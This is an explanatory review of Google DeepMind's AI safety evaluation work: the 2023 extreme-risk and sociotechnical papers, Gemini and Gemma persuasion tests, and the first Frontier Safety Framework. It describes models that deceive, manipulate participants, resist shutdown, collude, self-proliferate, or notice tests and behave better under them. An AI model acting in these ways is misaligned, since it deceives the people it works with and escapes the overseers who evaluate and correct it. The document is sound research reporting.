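# Model-level and sociotechnical safety evaluation in Google DeepMind's papers

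## Background and the May 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities

Safety evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) means testing AI for its potential to cause harm. Companies test their own products before and after release, and governments and academic researchers also run tests. The results help companies decide whether to release a product, to whom, and with what protections.

These tests can examine a trained model by itself, the same model with filters and tools attached, a finished product in people's hands, or the product's effects on a society where millions use it. A finding about one may not apply to another. For example, a model that gives dangerous instructions in the laboratory may reach the public only with a filter that blocks them. A model may also mislead users who trust it too much, even if it passed every laboratory test.

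The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an *evaluation* as a systematic assessment of how a model or system performs, what it can do, where it is vulnerable or what effects it might have. A *model*, such as GPT-5, is a program that turns inputs into outputs, for instance a question into an answer. A *system*, such as ChatGPT, combines one or more models with other components, like a chat window, web access and content filters. *Deployment* means putting a system into operational use.

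Papers draw the line between a model and a system in different places. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI system" for a model, possibly with further training and filters, at the stage just before a company builds it into a product. Loose use of these terms can matter in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers noted that they had not received a description of the system, which would have settled whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the memory, tools and guardrails around it.

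Safety tests usually examine the model. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) says that most evaluations look at isolated prompts and responses without considering who is using the system or why. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers in older industries, by contrast, assess a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to web search changed the output of the models it tested, so a test run only through a programming interface (API) can miss features of the product people use.

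Google DeepMind published two papers in 2023 that take different approaches to safety evaluation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing models for skills that could enable very large harm and for any tendency to use those skills harmfully. Weidinger and colleagues proposed testing in three layers (capability, human interaction and systemic impact), so that evaluation also covers a system's users and society.

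### What counts as an extreme risk

The first paper appeared in May 2023. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others came from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities. Two of the ten, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, also co-wrote the October paper.

Developers at the time already tested models for bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text, but very few assessed catastrophic risks. Shevlane and colleagues thought this gap was dangerous because general-purpose models learn some abilities during training that their developers don't expect. A developer could unintentionally train a model skilled at deception or weapons design.

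"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines an extreme risk as one whose harm would be extremely large even relative to how widely the model is used. It gives rough figures of tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. Severe disruption of the social and political order also qualifies, such as war between states, a significant erosion of public discourse, or a widespread loss of power by publics and governments. The figures indicate scale, but the paper gives no method for calculating whether a given model reaches it.

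"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends that developers run two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations test how far a model is capable of causing extreme harm, and alignment evaluations test how far it has the propensity to do so. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities and describes the list as incomplete.

| Capability | What a model with this capability could do |
|---|---|
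| Cyber-offense | Find and exploit flaws in software or hardware, evade detection inside a network, plant subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict their effect on a person, impersonate a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape people's beliefs, promote narratives, talk people into acts they would otherwise refuse |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use influence among many actors |
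| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones, including biological ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles, in unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and deployment apart, and behave differently in each |
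| Self-proliferation | Escape its environment, earn money, rent computing power and operate other AI systems |

Most of these are offensive skills. Situational awareness is included because a misaligned model, one whose behavior departs from what its developers intended, could use it to evade oversight. The paper leaves out broadly useful abilities such as browsing the web, although those might also contribute to harm. According to the paper, the worst cases would probably combine several capabilities, but a model would not need all of them, because a user, hired workers or another AI could supply the rest. In *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, Kahn (2023) judged that existing language models could already more or less carry out cyberattacks and deceive people, and that they showed early signs of persuasion and long-term planning.

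### Persuasion as a worked example

Persuasion is an example of how researchers turn a row in that table into a test. The capability includes convincing people of true or false beliefs and getting them to act, ethically or unethically, through dialogue or social media posts. Nobody can measure all of this at once, and it would be irresponsible to test whether a model can persuade real people to commit crimes.

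Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind led a project that tests manipulation with a game called Make-me-say. The model receives a word and tries to get a human partner, who does not know the aim, to say it during a chat. Shevlane and colleagues describe the game in one sentence and report no scores.

OpenAI later adapted the game for automated testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *MakeMeSay*, a public implementation of OpenAI's version, allows 30 turns of conversation. The tested model wins if the other party says the codeword first without having worked out what it is. It loses if the other party never says the word or identifies it, and it breaks the rules if it says the word first. In OpenAI's tests, which used 32 games for each of 50 codewords, GPT-4o won 30% of the time and the later model o1 won 40%.

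In the automated version, a second AI model plays the human, which makes it practical to repeat the game many hundreds of times but removes the only person from a test of persuasion. The 40% win rate measures how well o1 steers a simulated partner, and people may be easier or harder to steer. Getting someone to say a harmless word is also quite different from changing a belief or prompting a harmful act, and TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation* likewise treats the game as a measure of one facet of the skill. The game also can't show a model's propensity to manipulate, because the tester instructs it to do so.

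### From test results to decisions

As a rule of thumb for interpreting these scores, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses the model or that it is misaligned. The tester therefore does not have to guess how many malicious users there will be. To deploy such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended.

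That assurance is hard to get, and the authors expected alignment evaluations to be the most difficult part of the program. Testers would check whether a model pursues long-term goals of its own, seeks power, resists shutdown, colludes with other AI systems against people, or gives malicious users access to its dangerous skills. Good behavior in one setting proves little about behavior in others. A model may state that it does not object to being shut down, yet try to prevent it when given a real chance. The paper suggests testing across as many settings as possible, setting traps where misbehavior is likely, and studying a model's internal workings as well as its behavior.

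"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also describes how test results should inform a developer's decisions. The results come from the developer's own staff, outside researchers with access to the model, and independent auditors. Before a large training run, the developer tests earlier and smaller models to try to forecast what the bigger one will be able to do, then repeats the tests at intervals during training. A sufficiently worrying result should delay or pause the run. Staff can then investigate the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a weaker model. A footnote advises developers to get used to the possibility of such delays and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

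In "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a risk assessment before deployment considers whether to release the model and with which guardrails. The developer can adjust the number of users, the uses it forbids, how long a chain of actions the model may take unsupervised, which tools the model can operate, and how closely its output is monitored. The paper recommends releasing the model in stages, with exposure growing as evidence of safety accumulates. It would extend such testing to models that a company uses only internally, for example to write code for its own AI researchers.

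On transparency, developers would report worrying results to one another and to regulators, share their risk assessments before release, publish findings for other scientists, and give demonstrations to policymakers. On security, they would isolate risky models from networks and tools, attack their own infrastructure to find its weak points, and keep the means to disable a model quickly. Most of this was still a proposal in 2023, though the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. A year later, Google DeepMind (2024) announced its own protocols, the Frontier Safety Framework.

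### Why test the model, and where the argument runs out

Regulators could classify AI by its use, as the draft European AI Act did in 2023 with its list of "high-risk" applications. Shevlane and colleagues argue that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in seemingly low-risk domains. In an example from their table, a coding assistant with strong cyber skills could insert bugs for someone to exploit later. Routine programming seems low-risk, so an assessment of the application alone would give no reason to look for those bugs. Shevlane and colleagues want tools for assessing both the domain and the model, and their paper focuses on the model.

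The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against this emphasis in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024). They say that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying its context. Their example is a phishing email, which is an ordinary email whose malicious part is the linked web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They argue similarly that information about biological weapons is already readily available, and that the hard part is obtaining materials, culturing cells and spreading the result.

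The phishing example is an argument against building refusals into models, which is a different project from finding out what models can do. On finding out what models can do, Narayanan and Kapoor hold a view close to that of the paper they seem to oppose. They want testers to give early warning of what attackers could do with the newest models, and Shevlane had used nearly the same phrase for his own proposal in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023). *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the modest claim that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where it is deployed.

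Their weapons example is a stronger objection because it bears on the rule of thumb. Whether a set of capabilities would "suffice" for extreme harm also depends on factors such as laboratory skills, access to materials, and the target's defenses. Assuming misuse settles the user's intentions but none of these other factors. Shevlane and colleagues concede much of this. The first limitation they list is "factors beyond the AI system". For example, a model might gain power from tools that appear after the test, or civilization might be less resilient than expected.

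They also exclude two kinds of risk from the paper's scope. The first is harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, for which they think existing tests of accuracy and robustness will mostly be enough. The second is structural risk, which depends especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. The idea comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) by Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who is also the last author of the 2023 paper. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the European railroads before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

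Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a second example that is closer to AI. An Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, and commentators at first blamed its vision. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, so a test of its detection alone could have found no fault. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors. At the time, the unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

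Leaving out structural risks is a reasonable division of labor, but it fits poorly with the definition of extreme risk. The listed extreme harms include war between states and the erosion of public discourse, both of which can have structural causes. A persuasion test might show that a model argues well, but the resulting harm to public debate would depend on who uses the model, on what platforms, and which sources people still trust.

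The tests themselves also have limitations. Testers may fail to imagine a route to harm, or may miss an ability the model already has. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Some abilities emerge only in larger models, which makes forecasts from small ones less reliable. A model that detects a test could behave better than it would in real use. This concern was mostly theoretical in 2023, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that outside auditing was immature and that people might trust a passed test too much. Testing can create new risks, since published results can spread dangerous techniques and developers can train a model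 to pass, much as Volkswagen rigged cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues call model evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

### What "model-level" includes

The paper's list of desirable qualities for a set of evaluations includes "model-level and system-level," which means studying models both with and without external tools, other models and output filters. Researchers can remove the filters to learn what an attacker might reach by getting around them, and add tools to learn what the model can do once a developer has connected it to a browser or a code interpreter.

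"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also calls for human help where automated tests fall short, either from raters who judge a model's output or from people who converse with it, as in the original version of the game Make-me-say. The paper recommends that evaluation continue after release, because users find applications and prompting tricks that developers did not anticipate, and developers update their models and give them new tools. It asks developers to monitor inputs and outputs, collect incident reports, and design new tests from what they observe.

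The plan includes people and context chiefly as a way to learn about the model. The partner in Make-me-say is there to show how well the model steers a conversation. Incident reports might reveal some harm to users, but none of the nine capabilities requires researchers to measure how those users' beliefs change over months of conversation.

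## October 2023: a paper that adds users and society to safety testing

Five months after the paper on extreme risks, thirteen Google DeepMind researchers published "Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems". The paper covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) and harms ranging from stereotyped pictures to lost jobs. Weidinger and colleagues argue that testing the technology is necessary but not enough to establish that a system is safe.

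### The argument from safety engineering

The argument draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's 2012 work on system safety. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions used to assess how each component or process step could fail, and treated the sum of those assessments as an assessment of the whole. This method fails when software and people interact freely, because an accident can then arise from the combination of parts. In the 2018 Uber crash, for example, the car's detection worked but engineers had disabled the emergency braking.

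Weidinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Testers can measure in a laboratory how often a system produces false statements, but whether those statements harm anyone depends on who uses the system and why, whether the product labels synthetic content, and whether readers can check claims against a reliable source. Weidinger and colleagues therefore treat a capability score as an early indicator of harm and want testers to measure the context as well.

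### The three layers

| Layer | What testers examine | Methods | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and filters | Benchmarks (fixed tasks with a scoring rule), ratings by human annotators, adversarial testing | Leaves out who uses the system, why, and in what circumstances |
| Human interaction | People using the system, and how well person and system perform together | Behavioral experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Slow and costly, often with small samples; says little about effects at scale |
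| Systemic impact | Society, the economy, the natural environment, or a smaller system such as a hospital | Staged release and pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Noisy data, causes that are hard to isolate, and evidence that often comes after release |

The capability layer covers fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and filters as well as the model itself, because the paper's definition of an "AI system" includes them. Testers at this layer might check whether a toxicity filter removes more content from some groups than others, how much energy the system uses, or how far its performance drops in other languages. None of these is among the nine dangerous capabilities in the May paper.

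Capability tests can fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Weidinger and colleagues cite a measure of harmful stereotyping based on associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon".

Many capability tests involve people, but usually as raters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) likens these raters to measurement instruments, because nobody studies how the model affects them. Tests at the human interaction layer measure the model's effect on people. Weidinger and colleagues hold that such tests always require human participants, and in 2023 they considered simulated participants too immature to inform decisions about AI development. By that rule, the automated version of Make-me-say belongs in the capability layer, because an AI model plays the person.

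Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, define interactive tests differently. They call a test interactive if it follows an exchange over many turns or measures the effect on users over time. A test with a realistic simulated user can therefore qualify, while a study in which people judge single replies does not. Their central example is a person who talks to an AI companion every day for months, and whose moods and decisions may change even though each reply would pass a standard safety test. To save money, they suggest that testers can look for a model's behavior alone once experiments on people have linked that behavior to an effect. This shortcut is only as reliable as the original experiment, and the link may weaken with new models or different users.

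The systemic layer includes effects that are too small to detect in individual users but matter across a population. For example, if many people write with the same few systems, their work may become more alike. A risk can also appear at more than one layer. A tester can measure a system's energy use at the capability layer, while a systemic study might examine how a data center's cooling affects the local water supply.

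Each layer adds context to the one before it, but evaluators need not work through them in order. Economists, for example, can study the effects of an earlier technology while a developer is still collecting training data. A good capability score does not remove the need for the other two kinds of test. The boundaries between layers are gradual. Adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, tests capability if the tester records what the system produced, and human interaction if the tester records how hard it was to make the system produce it.

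### Misinformation as a worked example

Weidinger and colleagues' longest worked example examines the risk of misinformation at all three layers. It mentions a case from May 2023, when an AI-generated image spread on Twitter and led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market dropped briefly.

At the capability layer, testers measure how often a system's output is false. They can compare its statements with Wikipedia or use a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it learned from human writing. But false output does not always mislead people. Hardly anyone would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, for example. "Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" therefore suggests also measuring how credible the output looks and whether it touches on a sensitive matter such as an election. Both are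 hard to measure automatically, and some automatic scores for image realism agree poorly with human judgment.

True output can mislead too. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model could score perfectly on factual accuracy and still supply material for misleading posts.

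At the human interaction layer, researchers test whether people form false beliefs. An experiment might ask participants to tell synthetic content from human work, or compare their political views before and after they read the synthetic content. One set of experiments found that people believed false stories more readily in video than in text. Researchers can also test remedies at this layer, such as labels on fake content. Some earlier studies found that labeling some items as fake made people more likely to believe unlabeled ones, so a technically flawless labeling tool could still mislead people.

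At the systemic layer, the concern is trust in shared media and the quality of public information. Researchers could survey trust in the news over several years, or measure how much false synthetic content people encounter. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* acknowledges that researchers can measure these harms only after a system has been in use for some time. Even then, a fall in trust might have other causes, such as politics or the conduct of the press.

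The example is a testing plan that Weidinger and colleagues did not carry out on any system. They also give no rule for weighing a poor result at one layer against a good result at another. They would leave deciding what is "safe enough" to legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected.

### The survey of existing tests

To find out what testers were already measuring, the authors and their reviewers collected every relevant evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Each entry had to be an academic paper or online report that evaluated a generative AI system and gave the results. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a metric, or a method such as adversarial testing or a user study.

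The authors sorted the entries by layer, by type of output, and by six areas of harm:

- representation and toxicity
- misinformation
- information and safety, such as leaks of private data
- malicious use
- human autonomy and integrity, such as manipulation
- socioeconomic and environmental harm

Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of the evaluations tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Three-quarters tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, 60 covered only text and 17% measured associations between binary gender and occupation. Age, religion and disability received much less attention.

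These figures cover only work published as of 2023, and they probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because companies seldom publish user tests that bear on safety. The survey also excluded methods that researchers had used only on other technologies, such as studies of social media and public trust, even though many methods for studying systemic effects come from that kind of work.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with a more systematic search in a follow-up survey, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. They searched academic databases and other sources for English-language work published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and reviewed more than 200 evaluations. These included 95 on representation and toxicity and, as before, four on audio and none on video. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative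 AI systems* that less than 6% of those evaluations accounted for human interaction and less than 10% for broader context. In the October paper, the share for human interaction was the larger of the two, but both surveys' figures leave about 85% of evaluations at the capability layer.

A more recent count, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 later sources. It includes seven subjects, among them bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of content moderators. It leaves out effects that depend on deployment, such as changes in trust or inequality, so it cannot show whether testing of the two outer layers has grown since 2023.

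### Who should run which tests

Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to test it:

- **Capability:** AI developers, who know the most about their systems and control how they build them.
- **Human interaction:** application developers, who turn a system into a product and can study its users.
- **Systemic impact:** third parties such as governments and civic groups, which have specialist knowledge and, in the case of governments, a duty to protect the public over the long term.

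Everyone has some responsibility for every layer. A company that builds both the model and the product, as Google does, may have the main responsibility for the first two layers.

This division still allows a developer to leave most questions about society to others, and a company that only sells access to its model could leave most questions about users to its customers. These outsiders may lack the data they need. Weidinger and colleagues point out that application developers may hold proprietary records of how people use a system, and that these records are valuable for studying systemic impact. A government studying how a chatbot affects employment or elections might need them, but Weidinger and colleagues propose no duty to share them.

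Evidence from 2025 suggests that this is a practical problem. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own reports on social impact were sparse, often superficial, and declining in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly, but only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as where their training data came from and what a model cost to build. In interviews, developers indicated that they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped with product adoption or legal compliance.

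There are also reasons for outsiders to test capabilities. Weidinger and colleagues want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers, because a developer that runs the same test often will tend to tune its system to it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a developer has an incentive not to find out how strong a hacking tool could be built from its model, because it might then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something attackers could use.

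### The problem of late evidence

Nobody can observe how a system changes public trust or the labor market until people have used it. If the possible harm is severe, waiting for field data may mean letting the harm happen first. This is the main objection to relying on the outer layers, and Weidinger and colleagues accept much of it. They write that evidence from studies after release "arrives too late" to guide development and prevent real-world harm. They also cite Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that evaluation can do more to shape a technology early on, when less is known about its effects.

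Their reply is that testers can get some evidence earlier, in three ways:

- **Forecasts.** Researchers can compare a system's expected abilities with the tasks that make up a job. This shows which jobs are exposed to AI, but not whether the workers will become more productive or be replaced.
- **Staged release.** A hospital or business can try a system under close observation before others adopt it. A small trial may find effects that disappear once everyone uses the system, and it already exposes some people to risk.
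- **Comparable technologies.** The effects of earlier technologies can suggest what to look for. The authors advise caution where the resemblance is loose.

These methods suit harms that build up slowly and that a company can reduce by changing its product. They are much weaker against risks like an engineered pandemic, where a single failure during a trial could be catastrophic. For such risks, Shevlane and colleagues' approach of testing capabilities and assuming misuse can provide a warning that field data could not provide in time. But testing before release can miss other problems, such as reliance on outdated information, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes may appear only in real-world use.

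Weidinger, Raji and colleagues use medicine as a model for combining the two kinds of evidence. Drug makers test a product in stages before releasing it, and regulators then collect reports of side effects. In the United States, such reports helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. This led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues want AI developers to similarly use what they learn after release to improve their pre-release tests.

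### The place of "extreme" risks

Weidinger and colleagues discuss extreme risks briefly near the end of their paper. They put "extreme" in quotation marks and cite Shevlane and colleagues for the idea. In their account, research on present-day harms and on extreme risks developed in separate communities, with different views on evidence and on how soon the harms would arrive. They think advances in generative AI are bringing the two together and offer the three layers as a framework both can use.

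The paper uses dangerous biological information as an example. At the capability layer, testers would check whether a system can produce such information. At the human interaction layer, they would study whether someone using the system as a laboratory assistant might make a dangerous compound by accident, and how hard it would be to misuse the system on purpose. At the systemic layer, researchers would model how a resulting biological hazard could spread.

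Such tests would supply some of the information about users and circumstances that the May paper's rule of thumb leaves out. But Weidinger and colleagues offer no comparable rule for deciding when a system is too dangerous to release. They say organizations must be able to delay, stop or suspend deployment when they detect a risk, but don't specify which results should lead to that decision.

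## December 2023 to August 2024: Gemini tests, a joint report and the first Framework

Google DeepMind released Gemini, a family of models that work with text, images, audio and video, in December 2023. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) reports that both 2023 papers informed the safety tests the company ran before the launch. The May paper's influence is easier to trace, because the company called one group of tests "dangerous capabilities" and credited Shevlane and colleagues for the idea.

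### Dangerous capability tests on Gemini

In December 2023 the company disclosed only that it was testing for dangers such as biohazards, persuasion and cyberattack. It later published results in five areas for the two larger models, Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra.

| Area | What testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Set hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information; asked it to spot flaws in source code | Solved various entry-level exercises, struggled with longer exploration and planning, spotted few flaws accurately |
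| Persuasion and deception | Had the models talk one-to-one with human participants | Sometimes deceived or influenced people; mixed overall |
| Self-proliferation | Gave AI agents built on the models difficult tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves | Not close to success on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Gave the models an incentive to examine and modify the infrastructure around them | Generally failed to notice the opportunity without hints |
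| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Had experts judge answers to adversarial questions; set multiple-choice and other closed-ended questions | Unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm |

These tests covered six of the nine capabilities in the May paper's list, which counts persuasion and deception separately. No test was dedicated to political strategy, long-horizon planning or AI development, although the hacking exercises showed that the models planned poorly.

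Experts rated each answer to the biological, radiological and nuclear questions for accuracy and for how useful it would be to a non-expert. No non-expert tried to use the answers, so the usefulness ratings depend on how well experts can guess what a non-expert could do with the answers.

The company ran dangerous capability tests only on versions of Gemini with greater or new capabilities. It ran its content tests, which look for output such as hate speech or dangerous advice, on every fine-tuned version that went into a Google product. Some tests examined the model alone, and others examined Gemini Advanced, a chatbot with safety filters. The hacking exercises covered both, as the May paper had recommended.

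In one method, which they described as "sociotechnical", the testers attacked the model to see whether its failures fell more heavily on some demographic groups. They judged the output using medical expertise, fact-checking and people's lived experience. Although this method uses social knowledge, it still measures the model's output, so it would mostly count as a capability test in the October paper's scheme.

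### Persuasion tests on people

The company gave no figures for Gemini's "mixed" results on persuasion. *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team's report on a family of open models, gives figures for a similar set of tests. Anyone can download these models and the company cannot take them back after release, so it can act on test results only before then.

The Gemma Team ran four persuasion tests with participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Two of the reported samples had 100 participants.

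- **Charm Offensive:** The participant and the model played old friends catching up. Afterward, 80% of participants agreed that they had felt a personal connection with Gemma 2, and 65% found it trustworthy.
- **Hidden Agenda:** Participants expected a chatbot that would help them learn something new, but the model had a secret goal. Gemma 2 persuaded 34% to click a suspicious link, 9% to look up a researcher's email address and 11% to run obscure code in their browser.
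- **Money Talks:** The model tried to persuade participants to give part of a £20 bonus to charity. Average donations ranged from £2.61 to £4.10 across four models and a group that had no conversation, with no significant difference between Gemma 2 and the rest.
- **Web of Lies:** The model argued for an answer to a simple factual question, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. In half of the conversations it argued for the wrong answer.

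In Web of Lies, participants reported which answer they believed and how confident they were, before and after each conversation. The testers compared the models with human persuaders. In the table below, a minus sign means participants moved away from the correct answer, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Persuader | Shift when arguing for the correct answer | Shift when arguing for the wrong answer |
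|---|---|---|
| Human | 20% ± 13% | −23% ± 14% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 22% ± 5% | −9% ± 4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 21% ± 5% | −1% ± 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20% ± 5% | −3% ± 5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18% ± 5% | 1% ± 4% |

Gemma 2 was about as persuasive as a human when arguing for true claims but had almost no effect when arguing for false ones. The human estimate for false claims is imprecise, but its interval doesn't overlap with Gemma 2's. The human interval does overlap with that of Gemini 1.0 Pro, which misled people more than the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra did.

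The model may have scored low because it lacks the skill to mislead or because its training made it reluctant to try, since the testers used versions already fine-tuned to follow instructions and avoid harm. If it was reluctant, someone who retrained the model could get a different result, which matters for an open model. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended fine-tuning and careful prompting to bring out hidden abilities.

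Web of Lies can serve both approaches, and its place among the three layers isn't obvious. By the rule of Weidinger and colleagues, it belongs in the human interaction layer because it measures a change in people's beliefs. But the Gemma Team presented it as a test of a capability relevant to extreme risks and cited the May paper.

It is a limited study of human interaction, though, because the conversations were short, the questions were trivia, and nobody was using a real product for their own purposes. The Gemma Team suggested that participants in Hidden Agenda complied partly because they trusted a study on Prolific. Researchers would have to vary the setting as well as the model to find out how much that trust mattered.

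### The joint report of April 2024

Some of the people who wrote the two 2023 papers had meanwhile worked together on a report, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*. Eight of its 19 authors had worked on at least one of the papers. Of the two people who had worked on both, Iason Gabriel was an author of the report but Nahema Marchal was not. Laura Weidinger was one of three lead authors, and the two senior authors were Allan Dafoe, from the May paper, and William Isaac, from the October one.

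Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues argue against treating AI ethics and AI safety as separate fields of research. They distinguish established harms, such as biased output and privacy violations, from emerging risks, such as AI-assisted production of biological weapons. In their experience, evaluating both requires much the same methods, infrastructure and institutions. They urge researchers to work together "rather than operating in silos".

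Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini served two purposes. Engineers regularly ran *development evaluations* to compare versions of a model and improve it. A group outside the development team ran *assurance evaluations* to inform the decision to release the model, using prompts that the developers had not seen.

The separation guards against test questions leaking into the training data, which could let a model score well from memory. It also guards against engineers tuning a model to the test, the risk that led the October paper to call for secret tests. For Gemini, the assurance testers therefore passed only general findings back to the developers. Their tests covered both ordinary content policies and dangerous capabilities in a single process. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a similar internal group that would report directly to the organization's leaders.

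Senior-level review was more divided. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, reviewed work on ethical and safety grounds and set targets for Gemini in areas such as child safety. The Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Safety Council dealt with extreme risks. Specialists may well judge a biological threat better than a general panel, and two councils can still cooperate, but Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues do not explain how the councils would handle a risk that concerned both, such as large-scale manipulation.

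The tests also leaned toward model-level evaluation. The report focuses mainly on "core AI models" and on early indicators of harm, such as outputs that might lead to it. The safety teams relied heavily on fixed question sets that a computer could grade, and used automated tools in place of human raters to keep up with demand. Human testers did hold adversarial conversations with Gemini, changing tactics as it replied, but their job was to find unsafe output.

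The paper acknowledges the gap and repeats the October paper's point that testing a model in isolation cannot show whether its false answers will mislead anyone. It describes experiments on people as a way to expand its methods, and names an internal committee that reviews such studies. It concludes that the field should measure "what matters, not what is easy to measure". Its own reliance on automatically graded questions did not yet meet that standard.

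Part of the reason is that a model in training has no users to study. Product teams took over later. They added filters, released products gradually to trusted testers, ran checks for particular countries or languages before entering new markets, and monitored user feedback. This is close to the October paper's division of labor, with Google as both model developer and application developer.

### How the first Framework works

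In May 2024 Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it aimed to implement by early 2025. The document addresses severe risks "at the model level" and leaves other risks to Google's existing safety practices. It is organized around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model may pose heightened risk without protective measures.

To set a Critical Capability Level (CCL), analysts identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a domain, then work out the minimum capabilities it would need. In biology, for example, non-experts do not know how to obtain or use many dangerous agents. A model could remove that obstacle by suggesting plausible attacks or giving detailed instructions. The corresponding CCL is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, compared with other means available to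 that person. Version 1.0 of the Framework has seven CCLs in four domains.

| Domain | A model reaches a CCL if it could |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known threat, or help an expert develop a novel one |
| Cybersecurity | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organizations, or enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
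| Machine learning research | Significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or fully automate it at a fraction of the cost of human labor |

The company planned a set of "early warning evaluations" for each CCL to detect when a model was approaching it. Passing them is a warning that the model is getting close. The company aimed to repeat the tests after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines model size, training data, computing power and algorithmic progress.

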